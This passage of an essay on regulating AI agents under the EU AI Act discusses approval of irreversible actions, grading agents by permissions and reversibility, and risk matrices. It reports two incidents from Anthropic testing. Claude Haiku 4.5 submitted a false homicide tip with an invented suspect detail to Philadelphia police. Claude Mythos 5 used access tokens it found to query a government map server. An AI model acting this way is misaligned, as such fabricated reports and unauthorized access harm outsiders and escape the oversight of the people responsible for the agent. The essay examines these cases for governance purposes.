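The café owner could instead approve only irreversible actions and let the agent do the rest freely. If 10 of the 200 actions are irreversible, checking them for 30 seconds each takes five minutes. Even if she spends three minutes on each, it takes half an hour.

Without any check, the chance of at least one error among the ten is about 5%. If she catches four errors out of five, that chance falls to about 1%. There is still a 61% chance of at least one error among the other 190 actions, but she can correct those later. This kind of oversight barely reduces the number of mistakes, but it should reduce the number that do lasting damage.

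The method depends on someone correctly labelling the irreversible actions in advance. A booking may be free to cancel until the evening before and impossible to cancel afterwards. An action can also be reversible for the user but not for other people. Cancelling the plumber may cost the owner nothing but leave the plumber without work that day.

Harm may also build up before the agent asks for approval. In the café example, scoring the 60 enquiries changes nothing outside the agent, so the first irreversible action is sending the replies. The owner may see a request to send 54 polite letters, with no sign of how the agent chose the recipients. If she clicks "yes", she approves the last step of a decision she has not reviewed. If the agent left the 54 enquiries unanswered, the jobseekers would lose the same chance, but the owner would have no action to approve.

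### The false murder tip

In July 2026 an AI agent sent Philadelphia police a false homicide tip, an irreversible action that its instructions had not forbidden. Anthropic was running an automated test in which its model Claude Haiku 4.5 had to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), which quotes the company's report, the instructions barred Claude from logging in, opening accounts, giving personal data, buying things or sending anything destructive. They ruled out many actions that are hard to undo, but not submitting forms.

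One of the pages, on PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, described an unsolved murder. The Philadelphia police use the site to collect tips from the public. On 18 July, Claude filled in the tip form. Its message offered possible information about the case and mentioned "someone matching the description" near the street named on the page, although the website contained no description of the killer. Claude left the name and contact fields empty and submitted the form.

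The tip was marked as spam and never reached investigators. Anthropic did not discover it until 28 September, according to PhillyVoice's *Anthropic AI model submitted false tip about a homicide case* (2026), though that article dates the tip itself to 28 July. The police learned of it only when Anthropic told them on 7 October, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). That was 81 days after the submission. Anthropic's own report gives 8 October as the date it told them. The police then found the tip in their records and called the delay "unacceptable".

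Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes the incident as one of several with "minimal real-world impact". The company thinks Claude was only producing example content and was not trying to mislead anyone. That may be right, but the impact was small partly because of luck. If the tip had got through, detectives might have spent time on it and the victim's family might have hoped for an answer. If the page had also described a suspect, police might have questioned an innocent person who lived nearby and fitted the description.

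Nobody outside Anthropic could contest the tip before October. The police could not opt out of receiving messages from AI agents through a public form. No employee approved the submission, so nobody could override it. The police could have dismissed the tip as worthless, but the form did not identify the sender as software or give them anyone to ask. Anyone the police questioned because of the tip would have known even less. People can contest an action only after they learn of it, and here they depended entirely on the company to discover its own mistake.

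The AI Act's tiers would probably not have helped if this had happened in an EU city. Annex III covers certain systems used by the police or on their behalf, but not a system that sends the police a message. The incident also took place during internal testing, which might fall under the Act's exclusion for research. The transparency rules require providers to make sure people know when they are dealing with a machine, but it is unclear whether those rules cover a form that an officer reads later.

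A right of appeal would have helped the police less than a rule requiring agents to identify themselves and give a contact address whenever they write to outsiders. With that information, the police could have discarded the tip or asked about it the next morning. The rule would be less useful to people affected by a message they never receive, such as a suspect named in a tip.

### Do the existing tiers stretch to agents?

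Some law firms share the Commission's view that existing definitions cover agents. CMS concludes that an agent's tier depends on where people use it and what effects it could have, and adds that autonomy increases the risk. Steptoe's *AI Agents Navigating Emerging Risks and Compliance Challenges Under EU Law* points out that extensive regulation already applies to agents. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) lists the GDPR, the Digital Services Act, the Cyber Resilience Act and the revised Product Liability Directive among the laws that apply.

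This approach avoids the need for a legal definition of an agent, which would be difficult to write because, as the Commission notes, the boundary between agents and other AI is blurry and still changing. It also works well when the purpose is clear. A provider that sells an agent for screening job applicants has to meet the high-risk requirements, however many steps the agent takes.

*Governing AI Agents Under the EU AI Act* (Staes-Polet, 2025), from the AI governance non-profit The Future Society, examines how these rules fit together. It describes an agent as a general-purpose model with added scaffolding, meaning the software that lets the model use tools and carry out a plan. The Act's rules for models and its rules for systems can therefore both apply, with responsibilities spread across model providers, system providers and deployers.

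Two of The Future Society's researchers, Gardhouse and Oueslati, are more critical in later work with Kolt, a law professor. They argue that the Act rests on tacit assumptions that a system has clear boundaries when it goes into use, that its risks stay fairly stable and that each party has a distinct role. All three assumptions are harder to sustain for agents. A model's developer cannot foresee every risk of connecting it to particular tools, and the company that connects them may know little about the model. The three also think that regulators who check only occasionally lack the means to oversee agents and intervene in their actions.

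The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because a law can cover agents without sorting them well by risk. The law covers the café owner's agent as an AI system with a tier, duties and a provider. But if the provider has excluded recruitment as a use, the agent can reject 54 jobseekers without being classed as high-risk.

### Grading by autonomy, permissions and reversibility

Another approach is to grade agents by what they can do without a human. Gardhouse and colleagues refer to two papers from 2025 whose ideas a regulator could adapt, though neither paper rewrites the AI Act's tiers. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, by Feng and colleagues, distinguishes five levels by whether the user acts as an operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, by Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, describes agents by their autonomy, their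 power to affect their surroundings, the complexity of their goals and the range of their tasks.

A scheme based on permissions and reversibility might look like this. The levels and duties are illustrative.

| What the agent can do without approval | Example from the café | Possible duties |
|---|---|---|
| Read and advise | Compare ovens | No extra duties |
| Take actions that are easy to undo | Make a booking with free cancellation | Keep a log |
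| Take irreversible actions that mainly affect the user | Pay a deposit of up to €200 | Also enforce spending limits and provide a way to stop the agent |
| Take irreversible actions that affect outsiders | Turn down a jobseeker | Also identify the agent, give a contact for complaints and get approval for serious actions |

The main advantage is that the owner and provider can know an agent's permissions before it starts work, even if they cannot predict its tasks. The café agent would be on the top level because it can write to strangers, whether or not anyone expected it to recruit staff. Restricting permissions also limits the harm an agent can do. An agent without a bank card cannot easily waste the owner's money, whereas one with a card may still do so if a human reviewer approves every payment.

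But permissions are a poor guide to severity. A CV-ranking tool that only advises would be at the lowest level, although its advice can lead to people being rejected for jobs. An agent that sends birthday cards to customers would be at the highest. Grading by permissions therefore works better as an addition to the purpose-based tiers than as a replacement. The Act's transparency duties already work this way, since they apply regardless of a system's tier.

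Agents may also gain access that nobody meant to give them. Bot Mutiny reports another case from Anthropic's October disclosure, in which Claude Mythos 5 found access tokens in the settings of a local government's property map and used them to query the map's server directly. Anthropic has since built tools that, in its own tests, blocked all the cases it described. A regulator should therefore give little credit for limits that exist only in an agent's instructions, and more for limits that other software enforces.

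Levels of autonomy have a similar weakness because they depend on how people behave. For example, a user whose role is to approve requests is effectively just an observer if they approve every request without reading it.

The Commission must already consider autonomy when it changes Annex III, and can consider it when it designates models with systemic risk. But adding general duties based on an agent's permissions would go beyond the annex's eight areas and probably need new legislation.

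### Where would the matrices put an agent?

The matrix by Krafft and colleagues seems well suited to agents because it draws on a theory about delegating work, and the café owner has delegated work to her agent. She can inspect the agent's bookings and switch to another one, although the software is complex and mostly runs without review. A jobseeker whom the agent rejects can do neither and may not know that it exists. The scope for agency loss is therefore moderate for the owner and large for the jobseeker, so the same agent has at least two positions on one axis.

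The AI Ethics Impact Group has a criterion that fits the police tip better. It assigns class 3, just below a ban, to systems that operate without the knowledge of the people they affect. An agent that writes to strangers without identifying itself could fall into this class, which seems harsh for a booking assistant but would give its provider a good reason to add a label. Heesen and colleagues already consider limits that a permission scheme would use, such as a maximum price for a smart refrigerator's orders, but those limits protect the refrigerator's owner and not necessarily anyone else.

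The harm axis is harder to apply. To rate a credit-scoring system, an assessor can ask what a wrongful refusal does to a borrower and how many borrowers there are. For a general agent, the assessor does not know which decisions it will make, whom they will affect or whether anyone will be able to reverse them. Almost every agent with an email account goes near the top of the matrix if she assumes the worst, and near the bottom if she assumes a typical week of bookings and reminders.

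Some of the missing facts become available once people use the agent. Its logs could show what share of its actions affected outsiders, how many of those were irreversible, how often the agent identified itself, and how long its mistakes went unnoticed (72 days in the police case). A regulator could use these figures to decide which agents to inspect and whether to move one to a stricter tier. But a provider that has to know the agent's tier before selling it would not have them in time.
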